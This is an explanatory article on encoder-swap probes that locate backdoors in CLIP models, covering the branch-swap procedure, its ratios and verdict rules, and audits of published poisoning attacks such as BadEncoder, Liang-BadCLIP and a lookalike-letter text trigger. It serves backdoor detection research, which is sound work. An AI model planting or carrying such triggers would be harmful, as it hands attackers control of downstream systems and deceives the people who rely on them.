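# Component-repair probes: swapping or restoring encoders to find which part of a model carries a backdoor

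## What is a component-repair probe?

A component-repair probe is a test for finding which part of a machine-learning model causes a fault. The tester replaces one part of the faulty model with a clean version of that part and measures whether the fault disappears. The tester can also move the suspect part into a healthy model and measure whether the fault appears there.

When an AI system made of several parts misbehaves, the people running it usually see only the final output. They want to know which part is at fault because they may be able to discard it and keep the rest, or because other people have built the same part into other products. The idea of testing parts by repairing them predates its use in security. In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016) had crowdworkers simulate fixes to the parts of an image-captioning system to learn which fix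 improved the captions most. More recently, researchers have used the test on backdoors, which are faults that somebody plants in a model on purpose, and especially on backdoors in CLIP, a widely reused model. Here, a component is any part of a model that can be replaced as a unit, such as an encoder or a layer.

### CLIP and its score

CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training) scores how well a piece of text fits an image. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes the original model, which OpenAI trained on 400 million image–text pairs from the internet. Its two main components are an image encoder, which turns a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a text encoder, which turns a sentence into an embedding of the same length. Each training step takes a batch of $N$ matching pairs and compares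 every image with every text, giving $N \times N$ combinations. It then adjusts the encoders to make the embeddings of the $N$ true pairs more similar and those of the $N^2 - N$ false pairs less similar. The original model was trained with batches of 32,768 pairs, or a little over a billion combinations per step.

Write $f_V$ for the image encoder and $f_T$ for the text encoder. The score of an image $x$ and a text $t$ is

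$$s(x,t) = \gamma \, \frac{f_V(x)^{\top} f_T(t)}{\|f_V(x)\| \, \|f_T(t)\|}.$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The factor $\gamma$ is a positive number that CLIP learns during training. It is the same for every pair, so it affects the model's confidence but not which text scores highest.

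This score can be used to classify images with no further training, which is called "zero-shot" classification. To sort photographs into ten kinds of object, the user writes one prompt per class, typically "A photo of a {label}.", and picks the class whose prompt scores highest against the photograph. Suppose the cosine is 0.28 for the dog prompt and 0.24 for the cat prompt, and $\gamma$ is 100. The scores are then 28 and 24, and a softmax, which converts scores to probabilities, makes "dog" about 55 times as likely as "cat". Radford and colleagues reached 76.2% accuracy this way on ImageNet, a standard image-classification benchmark, without using any of its 1.28 million labelled training examples.

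Cosine similarity is symmetric, so the score between an image and the "airplane" prompt rises whether the image embedding has drifted toward the prompt embedding or the prompt embedding has drifted toward the image embedding. If a model labels a photograph of a car "airplane", the label alone is not enough to tell which encoder went wrong.

It matters which encoder did, because people often reuse one without the other. In *Beyond Native Success*, Xiang, Yang and Jiang (2026) group the uses of CLIP by the output they need. Some systems use only image embeddings, for instance to train a small classifier. Others use only text embeddings, to represent prompts or search queries. Retrieval, reranking and zero-shot classification need the score, which requires both encoders. The image generator Stable Diffusion, for example, uses CLIP's text encoder to process prompts, but not its image encoder.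 *The Platonic Defense* (2026) describes visual encoders as general-purpose feature extractors for many downstream tasks. According to *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (2026), developers typically deploy CLIP frozen, meaning that they don't change its weights. Any fault in a frozen encoder therefore remains in the systems built on it.

### Backdoors and how to measure them

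A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. The output the attacker wants is called the target. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses much the same definition in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. The standard example there is a small patch on an image that makes a classifier return the attacker's class. Without the trigger, the model should behave normally, so an ordinary accuracy test is unlikely to reveal the backdoor.

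Triggers can also be text. In *Rickrolling the Artist*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2022) altered only the text encoder of Stable Diffusion. Replacing a single Latin "o" in the prompt with the identical-looking Cyrillic letter then made the generator, in most cases, ignore the prompt and draw something else.

For a classifier, the natural measure is target success, $k/N$, where $N$ is the number of triggered test cases and $k$ is the number in which the model answers with the target. For example, if the model answers with the target for 990 of 1,000 triggered images, target success is 0.99.

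This number should be compared with a clean model's score as a baseline. With ten equal classes, that baseline is about 0.10. Xiang and colleagues measured about 0.099 for a clean CLIP on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten equal classes. People call this the chance level, though it probably has little to do with guessing. One test image in ten shows the target class, and a good classifier that ignores the trigger will label those images correctly. If the tester left them out, the baseline would fall toward zero.

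Measuring an attack's baseline success rate on a clean model is safer than calculating it. *BadEncoder* (2021) reports this baseline beside each attack score in its experiments, which put a backdoor into CLIP's image encoder alone. For a traffic-sign classifier built on that encoder, the attack succeeded 99.33% of the time, against 5.37% for the clean model. Calculating the baseline as an even split over the dataset's 43 kinds of sign would have given 2.3%.

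### Restoring and transplanting

The probe needs two models. One is the poisoned checkpoint, the saved weights that contain the backdoor. The other is a clean reference, a model of the same architecture that the tester believes to be free of the backdoor. Xiang and colleagues used CLIP with OpenAI's original weights as the clean reference, and all their poisoned checkpoints started from those weights. Because the architectures match, the score formula can combine embeddings from one model's image encoder with embeddings from the other's text encoder. A model that mixes clean and poisoned components like this is called a hybrid.

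Restoring means replacing a component of the poisoned model with its clean version. If the backdoor disappears, the poisoned version of that component was necessary for it. Transplanting means putting a poisoned component into the clean model. If the backdoor appears, that component is enough to produce it. Suppose target success is 0.99 in the poisoned model and 0.10 in the clean one. If restoring the image encoder lowers target success to 0.10, the backdoor depends on the poisoned encoder. If transplanting the poisoned image encoder into the clean model raises target success to 0.99, that encoder is also enough to produce the backdoor.

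An encoder can be necessary for a backdoor without being sufficient, and vice versa. If a backdoor works only when both encoders are poisoned, restoring either one removes it, but transplanting just one into a clean model does not reproduce it. If either encoder can produce the target alone, restoring one leaves the backdoor working through the other, so a tester who only restores encoders one at a time would wrongly clear both.

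In a model with only two components, restoring one component of the poisoned model produces the same hybrid as transplanting the other poisoned component into the clean model. For example, a clean image encoder joined to a poisoned text encoder is both the poisoned model with its image encoder restored and the clean model with a poisoned text encoder transplanted into it. So "the backdoor needs the poisoned image encoder" and "the poisoned text encoder is not enough" describe a single measurement and should not count as two pieces of evidence. To learn whether the poisoned image encoder is enough, the tester has to build the opposite hybrid, with a poisoned image encoder and a clean text encoder. In models with more than two components, restoring and transplanting produce different hybrids. Restoring one layer out of twelve leaves eleven poisoned layers in place, whereas transplanting one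 poisoned layer leaves eleven clean ones.

Activation patching, which replaces an internal activation during one run with its value from another run, has the same two directions. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress that there, too, neither result implies the other. Their labels can look reversed because they want to explain the normal behaviour, not the backdoor. They call putting clean values into a corrupted run a test of sufficiency, and the software library *reward-lens* (2026) uses the same label. The finding is the same, because if a clean encoder is sufficient to restore normal behaviour, the poisoned encoder it replaced was necessary for the backdoor.

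To learn which encoder is responsible for a backdoor, the tester has to feed the hybrid triggered inputs and compare its target success with that of the clean and the poisoned model. Hybrids can also be built without running this probe. In 2022, Struppek and colleagues joined their poisoned text encoders to CLIP's clean image encoder to check that ordinary accuracy survived the attack. The clean model scored 69.82% on their zero-shot image test, and the hybrids scored only a little lower, even with many backdoors in the text encoder. This kind of result shows how well the backdoor hides, but not which encoder carries it.

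The probe is an intervention because the tester changes one component, keeps the inputs and scoring fixed, and observes the effect on the output. Inspecting weights can show that two checkpoints differ, and a classifier trained on activations can detect a pattern that accompanies the backdoor, but the difference or pattern may not affect what the model does. Some detectors surveyed by NIST, including a classifier that needs thousands of example models for training, label a whole model as backdoored without identifying which encoder to replace.

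### Four meanings of "where the backdoor is"

People use "component-repair probe" to mean at least four different things, and much confusion comes from using evidence about one to answer a question about another.

They may mean the route by which the backdoor entered the model. An attacker can tamper with the images or captions in the training data, or modify the trained weights directly. NIST treats tampering with data and tampering with weights as separate kinds of attack, and adds that a supplier can deliver a component that is already poisoned. Swapping encoders provides little evidence about the route. Establishing it requires evidence about how the model was made. NIST describes one such method, poison forensics, which starts from an attack detected in use and traces it back to the malicious training examples.

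They may also mean the weights that changed. These can be found by subtracting the weights of a clean reference model, but the number of changed weights can be very small or very large. *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers* (2026) compares two kinds of attack on the text encoders of image generators. One adjusts the embedding of a single placeholder token and keeps the rest of the encoder frozen. The other fine-tunes the encoder, which disturbs the meaning of related, trigger-free prompts much more. If an attacker poisons CLIP's training pairs and trains both encoders on them, subtraction will find changes in both, and many of those changes may be unrelated to the backdoor.

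The probe directly measures the carrier, which is the component or combination of components through which the backdoor shows itself at inference. Xiang and colleagues call this the effective footprint and state that it is "not a parameter-level corruption claim". The carrier may not be the encoder that processes the poisoned data. ToxicTextCLIP, one of the attacks they examined, poisons captions, but the text encoder was not a carrier in their test. When they joined the poisoned text encoder to a clean image encoder, target success stayed at about the same level as in the clean reference.

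Which component counts as the carrier also depends on the readout, which is the task and score the tester uses to measure the behaviour. A product that uses only image embeddings never runs the text encoder, so a backdoor that depends on the text encoder cannot show up there, even if it would be severe in a search engine using the same checkpoint.

Finally, people may mean the place where someone can remove the backdoor or stop it from working, which can be far from the carrier. In the Stable Diffusion attack, the carrier was the text encoder. Struppek and colleagues point out that a filter for non-Latin characters could catch the lookalike letters before the prompt reaches any encoder, although it would probably miss triggers made of emojis or acronyms. They also note that a backdoor fails if the image generator cannot draw the target concept, for example because its developers filtered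 that concept out of the training data. In that case, the poisoned encoder still responds to the trigger.

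## How is an encoder-swap test run and scored?

Xiang and colleagues wrote the test down as a fixed procedure within DIFE (Deployment-Interface Footprint Evaluation), their framework for auditing backdoored CLIP checkpoints. They call it a branch swap, because each encoder is one branch of the model. The tester builds all four combinations of clean and poisoned encoders, measures target success for each, and works out from the four numbers which encoder carries the backdoor. The steps are:

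1. Freeze the poisoned checkpoint and the clean reference, so that no training takes place during the test.
2. Assign every weight in the model to the image encoder, the text encoder or neither.
3. Fix the readout, the trigger and the target, and keep them the same throughout.
4. Build the four combinations of encoders.
5. Measure target success for each, giving $a_{00}$, $a_{10}$, $a_{01}$ and $a_{11}$. The left digit stands for the image encoder and the right digit for the text encoder; 1 means poisoned and 0 means clean.
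6. Compute the localization signal, which is the difference between the fully poisoned and the fully clean model. If it is below 0.05, record the result as "weak" and stop, unless the attack needs a separate test of its mechanism.
7. Otherwise, compute three ratios and apply a decision rule to them.
8. Only then compare the verdict with the checkpoint's behaviour in practical uses such as image search.

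Xiang and colleagues put the comparison last so that the verdict is a real prediction. Nobody can adjust it afterwards to fit the results.

### Dividing up the weights

A mistake in step 2 can give the wrong answer. OpenCLIP's *clip model*, a documentation page for the open-source version of CLIP that Xiang and colleagues used, lists the parts by name. Everything under `visual` belongs to the image encoder. The text encoder's parts have no container of their own and sit at the top level of the model as `token_embedding`, `positional_embedding`, `transformer`, `ln_final` and `text_projection`. `transformer` is only the text transformer, despite its general name.

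Xiang and colleagues treat the visual encoder's weights as the image side and everything else except one number as the text side. The text side includes the token embeddings, the text transformer and the text projection, the matrix that maps text features into the space shared with images.

An encoder swap can miss a backdoor if it leaves out small parts such as the embedding and projection weights. In one experiment, Xiang and colleagues planted a text-triggered backdoor by changing only three weight tensors, all embedding or projection weights, and it still worked on 98.3% of the test images. If a tester tried to restore that checkpoint's text encoder by replacing only its transformer, the backdoor would survive in the supposedly clean encoder, and the tester would probably blame the image encoder.

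The only parameter that Xiang and colleagues assign to neither encoder is the logit scale, the factor $\gamma$ in CLIP's score. They take it from the clean model in all four combinations. $\gamma$ does not affect which text scores highest, so target success is the same with either model's value. The choice would matter for a measure based on probabilities, such as the share of images that the model assigns to the target with more than 90% confidence. With that measure, even the "fully poisoned" combination could score differently from the checkpoint that the attacker released.

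The two unmixed combinations serve as a check on the procedure, since they should reproduce the original models' scores. For the image-encoder attack worked through below, the fully poisoned combination scored 0.9998, the same score Xiang and colleagues had measured on that checkpoint before separating its components.

### Choosing the readout, and when there isn't one

DIFE requires five decisions before any measurement: which CLIP output the task uses, where the trigger enters, what counts as the target outcome, which metric to use, and, if that metric is a difference, which reference condition to compare against.

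For image triggers, Xiang and colleagues used zero-shot classification of CIFAR-10 test images with the trigger added. Their default target was "airplane".

A text trigger needs a different readout, because there is nothing to add to the image. The trigger was added to the prompt for another class, "automobile" by default, and the model was shown photographs of airplanes. Target success was the share of these photographs for which the triggered automobile prompt scored higher than every other prompt, including the ordinary airplane prompt. A clean CLIP seldom confuses airplanes with automobiles, so the baseline for this readout was about 0.001, compared with about 0.10 for image triggers. Because a target success of 0.10 is at baseline in the image-trigger readout but about a hundred times the baseline in the text-trigger readout, all four encoder combinations have to be scored with the same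 readout.

Some pairings of trigger and task have no valid readout. For example, a product that uses only CLIP's image encoder has nowhere to put a text trigger. Xiang and colleagues record such a case as not applicable, and do the same if the target cannot occur as an output of the task or if a metric needs a reference condition that is missing.

Recording zero instead would be a mistake because zero is a measurement. In ten-class image classification, a clean model scores about 0.10, so a true zero would mean that the trigger makes the model less likely to predict the target class.

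Zeros also distort averages. Suppose a backdoor works 99% of the time in a search engine but can't be triggered in four other products because they use only images. Counting those four as zeros gives an average of about 0.20, which understates how well the backdoor works where it can be triggered. Xiang and colleagues leave products where the backdoor can't be triggered out of their averages and do not count them as evidence of safety.

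Running the branch swap anyway would not help, because the tester would have to use ordinary images and the text encoder would never run. If the attack had not changed the image encoder, all four combinations would score at the baseline, so the signal would be zero and the procedure would return "weak" for a backdoor that may be very strong elsewhere.

Xiang and colleagues still use the resulting number to check that the image encoder had stayed clean, reporting a target success of 0.0017 for an image-only classifier built on a checkpoint with a text trigger. Their main results table marks the same pairing as not applicable. They also distinguish these cases from gaps that more experiments could fill, such as other CLIP architectures they did not test.

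### Reading the four numbers

Xiang and colleagues reproduced the *BadEncoder* attack, which uses an image trigger, and measured these values of target success:

| | Clean text encoder | Poisoned text encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Clean image encoder | $a_{00} = 0.0988$ | $a_{01} = 0.0988$ |
| Poisoned image encoder | $a_{10} = 0.9998$ | $a_{11} = 0.9998$ |

If they used all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the clean model labelled 988 triggered images "airplane" and the poisoned model labelled 9,998 that way.

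In the table, the clean model's target success is 0.0988. Swapping in the poisoned image encoder raises it to 0.9998, so that encoder is enough to produce the backdoor. The poisoned text encoder is not enough, since swapping it in instead leaves target success at 0.0988.

The same numbers also show the effect of restoring each encoder in the poisoned model, where target success is 0.9998. Restoring the image encoder leaves a clean image encoder with a poisoned text encoder, and target success falls to 0.0988, so the backdoor depends on the poisoned image encoder. It doesn't depend on the poisoned text encoder, because target success stays at 0.9998 when only that encoder is restored.

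Transplanting and restoring correspond to what Heimersheim and Nanda call noising and denoising in activation patching. Testers who use activation patching often run only one of the two, and *reward-lens* uses noising by default. With two encoders, the same four measurements include both, so the tester doesn't have to choose.

This example is mainly a check on the method. *BadEncoder* changes only the image encoder, so the "poisoned" text encoder should be identical to the clean one, and the two columns of the table had to match when it was swapped. The row shows that the procedure returns the right answer when the answer is already known.

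For the same reason, the zero-shot experiments in *BadEncoder* can be scored as branch swaps even though they included no hybrids. The clean model's score serves as both $a_{00}$ and $a_{01}$, and the poisoned model's as both $a_{10}$ and $a_{11}$. On STL10, another set of photographs in ten classes, target success rose from 10.08% to 99.96%, a signal of about 0.90. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, it rose from 53.55% to 100%, a signal of only 0.46. The SVHN signal is smaller because the clean model, which read only 11.73% of the digits correctly, already answered with the target digit more than half the time.

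### The three ratios

To compare the encoders when baselines differ this much, Xiang and colleagues divide each change by the full effect. With the localization signal written as $|a_{11} - a_{00}|$, their ratios are

$$\text{VRS} = \frac{a_{10} - a_{00}}{(a_{11} - a_{00}) + \varepsilon}, \qquad \text{TRS} = \frac{a_{01} - a_{00}}{(a_{11} - a_{00}) + \varepsilon},$$

$$\text{CSS} = \frac{a_{11} - \max(a_{10}, a_{01})}{(a_{11} - a_{00}) + \varepsilon},$$

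where $\varepsilon = 10^{-8}$ keeps the denominator from being exactly zero when the two models score the same. VRS is the share of the full effect that the poisoned image encoder produces alone, and TRS is the same share for the poisoned text encoder. CSS is the share that remains after subtracting the effect of the stronger encoder.

For the CIFAR-10 example, the signal is $0.9998 - 0.0988 = 0.9010$. Then

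- VRS is $(0.9998 - 0.0988)/0.9010 = 1.00$,
- TRS is $(0.0988 - 0.0988)/0.9010 = 0$,
- CSS is $(0.9998 - 0.9998)/0.9010 = 0$.

The SVHN figures give the same three ratios, despite a signal half the size.

These ratios are called shares, but they can fall below 0 or above 1. When the signal is positive, a hybrid that scores higher than the fully poisoned model has a ratio above 1, and one that scores lower than the clean model has a negative ratio.

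CSS adds no information to the other two. Suppose the backdoor raises target success, so that $a_{11} - a_{00}$ is positive, and ignore the tiny $\varepsilon$. Adding and subtracting $a_{00}$ in the numerator of CSS gives

$$\text{CSS} = \frac{(a_{11} - a_{00}) - (\max(a_{10}, a_{01}) - a_{00})}{a_{11} - a_{00}} = 1 - \max(\text{VRS}, \text{TRS}).$$

The last step works because dividing by a positive number preserves order, so the hybrid with the higher target success also has the higher ratio. A report that VRS is 1.00 and CSS is 0 therefore contains only one finding. There are only two independent ratios, and together with the baseline and the signal they contain the same information as the four original measurements.

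VRS and TRS both start from the clean model, so they describe transplants. The matching figures for restorations follow from them. Restoring the image encoder takes target success from $a_{11}$ to $a_{01}$, and the share of the effect that disappears is

$$\frac{a_{11} - a_{01}}{a_{11} - a_{00}} = 1 - \text{TRS}.$$

TRS, not VRS, measures how much of the backdoor would go away with a clean image encoder.

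CSS can be misleading when the trigger makes the target less likely. Suppose the poisoned image encoder lowers target success from 0.50 to 0.20 and the text encoder has no effect. The signal is the absolute change, 0.30, so it passes the cutoff. VRS is correctly 1, but CSS is also 1 because its numerator and denominator are both $-0.30$. The two scores are therefore tied even though the image encoder is solely responsible. Counting how often the target loses, instead of how often it wins, makes the change positive and CSS 0.

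### From ratios to a verdict

If the signal is at least 0.05, Xiang and colleagues accept the largest ratio as dominant only when it is above 0.70 and at least 0.20 ahead of the next largest. They use four verdicts:

- Visual means that VRS is dominant. The backdoor follows the poisoned image encoder, and they expect it to appear in systems that reuse that encoder.
- Textual means that TRS is dominant. They expect the backdoor to appear in systems that take text queries.
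- Coupled means that the full combination produces the target, but cleaning any part of it brings target success back to about the baseline.
- Weak means that the probe found no stable effect to attribute to a component, usually because the signal was below 0.05.

The CIFAR-10 example is an easy case. Its signal of 0.9010 is far above 0.05, and VRS leads by 1.00, so the verdict is visual.

The margin can only affect the comparison between VRS and TRS, because CSS is determined by the other ratios. For a positive signal, if VRS is above 0.70 and larger than TRS, CSS must be below 0.30, so VRS already exceeds CSS by more than 0.40.

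A visual verdict means that the image encoder is the stronger carrier under this rule, but replacing that encoder may not remove the backdoor. Suppose the baseline score is 0.10, the fully poisoned model scores 1.00, the poisoned image encoder alone scores 1.00 and the poisoned text encoder alone scores 0.775. VRS is then 1.00, TRS is 0.75 and CSS is 0, so the verdict is visual. Yet restoring the image encoder would leave target success at 0.775. Anyone planning to replace it should check $a_{01}$, the score with only the text encoder poisoned.

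The rule also doesn't clearly classify a large signal without a dominant ratio. For example, if either encoder can produce the target alone, VRS and TRS are both 1, and "weak" would be a poor description of the backdoor.

Xiang and colleagues call their thresholds "conservative sanity checks rather than tuned hyperparameters", meant to prevent claims about an encoder based on tiny numerical differences. Among the five checkpoints in their branch-swap table, one had a signal of 0.0004, and the others had signals of at least 0.90 with a dominant ratio of at least 0.9999. Cutoffs of 0.60 or 0.95 instead of 0.70 would have given the same verdicts. The thresholds seem reasonable for cases this clear, but there is no evidence yet on how often they would produce wrong verdicts in borderline cases.

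Xiang and colleagues reached the one coupled verdict in their audit through a different test. They call it component repair, using the term more narrowly than its general sense of replacing a faulty part of a model. The attack combines a learned prompt with an image trigger, so sorting the weights into two encoders does not separate its working parts. They kept the task fixed and measured target success with both pieces, with only the prompt, with only the trigger, and with neither. The results form a two-by-two table like that of a branch swap, but its rows and columns represent the prompt and the trigger. Removing the trigger changes the input but not the model, so a coupled verdict from this test shows that the backdoor needs both pieces of the attack, not that it needs both poisoned encoders.

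## What did encoder swaps show about known CLIP backdoors?

Xiang and colleagues used the branch swap to audit six poisoned CLIP checkpoints. The image encoder carried the backdoor in three of them and the text encoder in one. The fifth checkpoint had too small an effect to attribute to either encoder, and the backdoor in the sixth needed both a learned prompt and an image trigger. In two of the four clear cases, the attack had changed only one encoder, so the backdoor's location was already known. Most of the new information comes from the other two, in which the attack trained both encoders.

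Five of the checkpoints reproduce published attacks. Xiang and colleagues designed the sixth attack, BadTextTower. All six use the same architecture, OpenCLIP's ViT-B/32. The swaps and most other tests used CIFAR-10. Xiang and colleagues also used COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, for image search, and CC3M, about three million captioned web images, for an attack on captions. Before testing a checkpoint on anything else, they confirmed that its backdoor worked on its intended task.

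Repeating some of the main classification measurements with three random seeds hardly changed the results. For one of the reproduced attacks, Liang-BadCLIP, target success averaged 0.9992 with a standard deviation of 0.0002. Each checkpoint has only one reported set of swap scores, so there is no direct measure of how much those scores vary between training runs. This probably doesn't matter for the four clear cases, because the effects are so large.

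### Attacks that train both encoders

In *BadCLIP*, Liang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a working CLIP model on poisoned image–caption pairs. This changed the weights of both encoders, and Liang and colleagues describe both as infected. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) also trained both encoders on data that included poisoned pairs. Xiang and colleagues call the first attack Liang-BadCLIP, because an unrelated attack is also named BadCLIP, and the second ContrastivePoisoning. Both attacks use a trigger in the image at inference.

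The swaps gave these values of target success:

| Checkpoint | Both encoders clean | Only image encoder poisoned | Only text encoder poisoned | Both encoders poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang-BadCLIP | 0.0992 | 0.9993 | 0.0994 | 0.9994 |
| ContrastivePoisoning | 0.0991 | 0.9999 | 0.0994 | 1.0000 |

Encoder swaps traced both backdoors to the image encoder. If the test used all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, restoring Liang-BadCLIP's text encoder lowered the number of "airplane" answers from 9,994 to 9,993, while restoring its image encoder lowered it to 994, two more than the clean model gave.

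An attack that trains through both images and text can change an encoder's weights without that change contributing to the backdoor. In zero-shot classification, the text encoder processes the same ten prompts whether or not the photograph contains the trigger, so only the image encoder's output can depend on the trigger. Liang and colleagues similarly explain that the infected model puts triggered images in the wrong part of the embedding space. *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* also describes image-trigger backdoors as a shift of the image embedding toward the target.

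The swap rules out the text encoder as the carrier in these two checkpoints, because the poisoned text encoder with a clean image encoder scores 0.0994, almost exactly the baseline. The text encoder could have been the carrier because a clean image encoder probably responds a little to a conspicuous patch, and poisoning could have moved the text encoder's "airplane" embedding toward that response.

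Carlini and Terzis recognised in 2021 that a model can learn to match a triggered image with a caption about the target by moving the image's embedding, the caption's embedding, or both. They wanted the poisoning to change the image encoder. They argued that it would if the poisoned images came with varied captions, because changing the embeddings of all those captions is harder than changing the image's. They also confirmed that the text encoder can be attacked. Their argument was about which solution is easiest to learn, and swapping encoders directly checks which one a particular checkpoint learned.

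In the original attack, Carlini and Terzis trained CLIP models from scratch with a different image encoder (a ResNet-50). With one training pair in 10,000 poisoned, their backdoor worked about half the time. In the reproduction, Xiang and colleagues planted the backdoor in a model that OpenAI had already trained, and it worked on every test image. A trained model has well-formed embeddings for ordinary captions, which may make it easier to move the embeddings of triggered images than those of the text. A model poisoned from the start of training might not carry the backdoor in the same part.

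### A backdoor in the text encoder

In BadTextTower, the backdoor is known to be in the text encoder, because Xiang and colleagues trained only that encoder and kept the image encoder frozen. The text-trigger readout measures how often the altered automobile prompt scores highest on photographs of airplanes. This target success rate was 0.0010 with two clean encoders and with only the image encoder from the poisoned checkpoint. It was 0.9910 with only the text encoder from that checkpoint and with both of its encoders. These rates correspond to 1 and 991 of the 1,000 airplane photographs in the CIFAR-10 test set.

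The two models had practically identical image encoders, so swapping them could not have changed anything. This result shows that the procedure can correctly trace a backdoor to the text encoder, but not where text-triggered backdoors usually sit.

A control experiment that Xiang and colleagues ran for BadTextTower is more informative on that question. They trained only the image encoder to produce the same backdoor, with the trigger still in the text, and target success was again 0.991. The number of weight tensors they trained is consistent with the control changing only the image encoder. They trained 152 in the control and 149 in BadTextTower's text encoder, which add up to the 301 they trained in a third version that changed both encoders.

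No swap was reported for the control, but none is needed to find which encoder carried the backdoor. The text encoder was clean, so the image encoder must have carried it, even though the trigger is a piece of text. This is possible because even a clean text encoder gives a prompt a slightly different embedding when a strange word is added. Training the image encoder can then move its embeddings of airplane photographs toward that altered embedding.

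### Poisoned captions

In *ToxicTextCLIP*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) poisoned training captions so that a text query containing the trigger would retrieve pictures of the target class. They trained a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder on one million pairs from CC3M. A target image then appeared in the top five results for 98.87% of queries when the trigger was a word and 99.81% when it was a sentence, compared with 2.64% without an attack.

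When Xiang and colleagues reproduced the attack, the top-five score on its native retrieval task was only 0.075. To give it a better chance, they tried eight versions with different amounts of poison, lengths of training and other settings. The best of these reached 0.215. They then tested whether the trigger also promoted the target when a product used the checkpoint to search for images or to reorder a list of results:

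| Version of ToxicTextCLIP | Native top-five score | Change in top-ranked targets, reranking | Change in top-ranked targets, retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 0.075 | −0.025 | −0.105 |
| Version with the highest native score | 0.215 | −0.050 | −0.125 |

A negative change means that the target came first less often when the query contained the trigger. None of the eight versions had a positive change on either task. Only the first version was tested on COCO, where the change was 0.000 for retrieval and −0.020 for reranking. The share of COCO searches with a target in the top five rose by 0.005, but that is one query out of 200. The swap's localization signal was 0.0004, which is consistent with there being little backdoor effect to find.

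From this, Xiang and colleagues conclude that poisoning captions doesn't necessarily make the text encoder a carrier. That is a reasonable caution, but ToxicTextCLIP is weak evidence for it. Their best version had a native score of 0.215, compared with about 0.99 in the original paper by Yao and colleagues, so the model may not have learned the backdoor well. The original result also came from triggered text queries that retrieved images, a use that Xiang and colleagues found to be unexposed. Yao and colleagues did not swap encoders, so their result doesn't show which encoder carries the backdoor either. Still, a weak copy is not enough evidence to call the strong version of the attack harmless in text search.

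The reranking test also could not have shown a large effect, because the target already came first in 98.5% of cases with the clean query. Even a perfect backdoor could have raised that rate by only 1.5 percentage points. In BadTextTower's reranking test, the rate rose from 3.5% to 100%.

A third test left more room for a backdoor to raise the target's selection rate. Xiang and colleagues gave CLIP models 1,005 fixed groups of candidate images and recorded how often each model selected a target. The clean model did so in 38.4% of groups and ToxicTextCLIP in 13.6%. The trigger may not have caused this drop, because the comparison changes the model as well as the query. Liang-BadCLIP, which has no text trigger, also selected the target less often than the clean model, in 23.1% of groups. The test does show that this copy of ToxicTextCLIP failed to promote the target even where it could have.

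### Where the poison enters and what carries it

Other cases are better evidence that a backdoor's route of entry and its carrier can differ. Liang-BadCLIP's poisoned data pairs altered images with captions about the target. Training on this data changes both encoders, but only the image encoder carries the backdoor. Replacing the text encoder lowers target success only from 0.9994 to 0.9993. In the BadTextTower control, the trigger is in the text, but the image encoder carries the backdoor.

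*CLIP-Inspector* (2026) studies prompt-tuned CLIP, in which a developer freezes both encoders and trains a small network to adapt the text prompts. An attacker who controls that training can plant a backdoor with an image trigger. A slight change to the image then causes a large change in the target's text embedding, while the image embedding stays almost the same. A branch swap would not find this backdoor, because both encoders are clean and exchanging them for the originals leaves the model unchanged. The tester would have to replace the small network instead.

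### Predicting which uses are exposed

Xiang and colleagues checked their predictions about which products would inherit each backdoor against the checkpoints' scores on six tasks. For the three checkpoints with a visual verdict, which predicts exposure wherever a product reuses the image encoder, the scores were:

| Checkpoint | Zero-shot classification | Classifier using only image embeddings | Image–text retrieval |
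|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 0.9998 | 0.9996 | 0.0001 |
| Liang-BadCLIP | 0.9994 | 0.9992 | 0.0001 |
| ContrastivePoisoning | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 0.0001 |

BadTextTower, which the swaps traced to the text encoder, worked in the text-query tasks. Xiang and colleagues ran 200 searches for cars over 5,000 COCO images, 250 of which showed aircraft. Without the trigger, no search returned an aircraft image in its top five results. With the trigger, every search did, and 52.5% ranked one first. In one example, the highest-ranked aircraft image moved from rank 886 to rank 1. The backdoor also controlled which image the model selected from groups that a clean generator had made in advance. BadTextTower selected the target in all 500 groups, compared with 24.8% for the clean CLIP model.

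Xiang and colleagues count this as four correct predictions out of four. They leave out ToxicTextCLIP, because its signal was too small, and the attack that needs both a prompt and a trigger, because the branch swap doesn't apply to it. They caution that the count is "not a large-sample generalization estimate". A rule that was right only 47% of the time would get all four right about once in twenty attempts. Of the 36 pairings of six checkpoints with six tasks, 18 have no valid score, for example because the trigger can't enter the task.

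Some of the remaining scores were already used in the diagnosis, so they would agree with it whatever the verdict was. The zero-shot scores in the table are the fully poisoned scores from the swaps, because the task is the same. BadTextTower's score of 0.991 on prompted classification is also its fully poisoned swap score.

Classifiers that use only image embeddings are a more independent test. They involve no text encoder and have to be newly trained on the image embeddings, so the backdoor could have failed to carry over. Carlini and Terzis found that a backdoor could work in a zero-shot classifier but not in a simple classifier trained on the same model's image embeddings. This may be because the trigger moves an image toward the target's text embedding, and the new classifier may not assign that position to the target class. The scores of 0.9992 for Liang-BadCLIP and 1.0000 for ContrastivePoisoning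 are therefore informative, even though the triggers, targets and dataset were the same as in the diagnosis. The BadEncoder score is less informative because *BadEncoder* had already reported near-perfect success on such classifiers in 2021.

The retrieval, reranking and selection results for BadTextTower are separate measurements from the diagnosis, and they show that the effect extends beyond ten CIFAR-10 prompts. But Xiang and colleagues designed the attack for text-driven products, so its success on these tasks is a weak test of the prediction rule.

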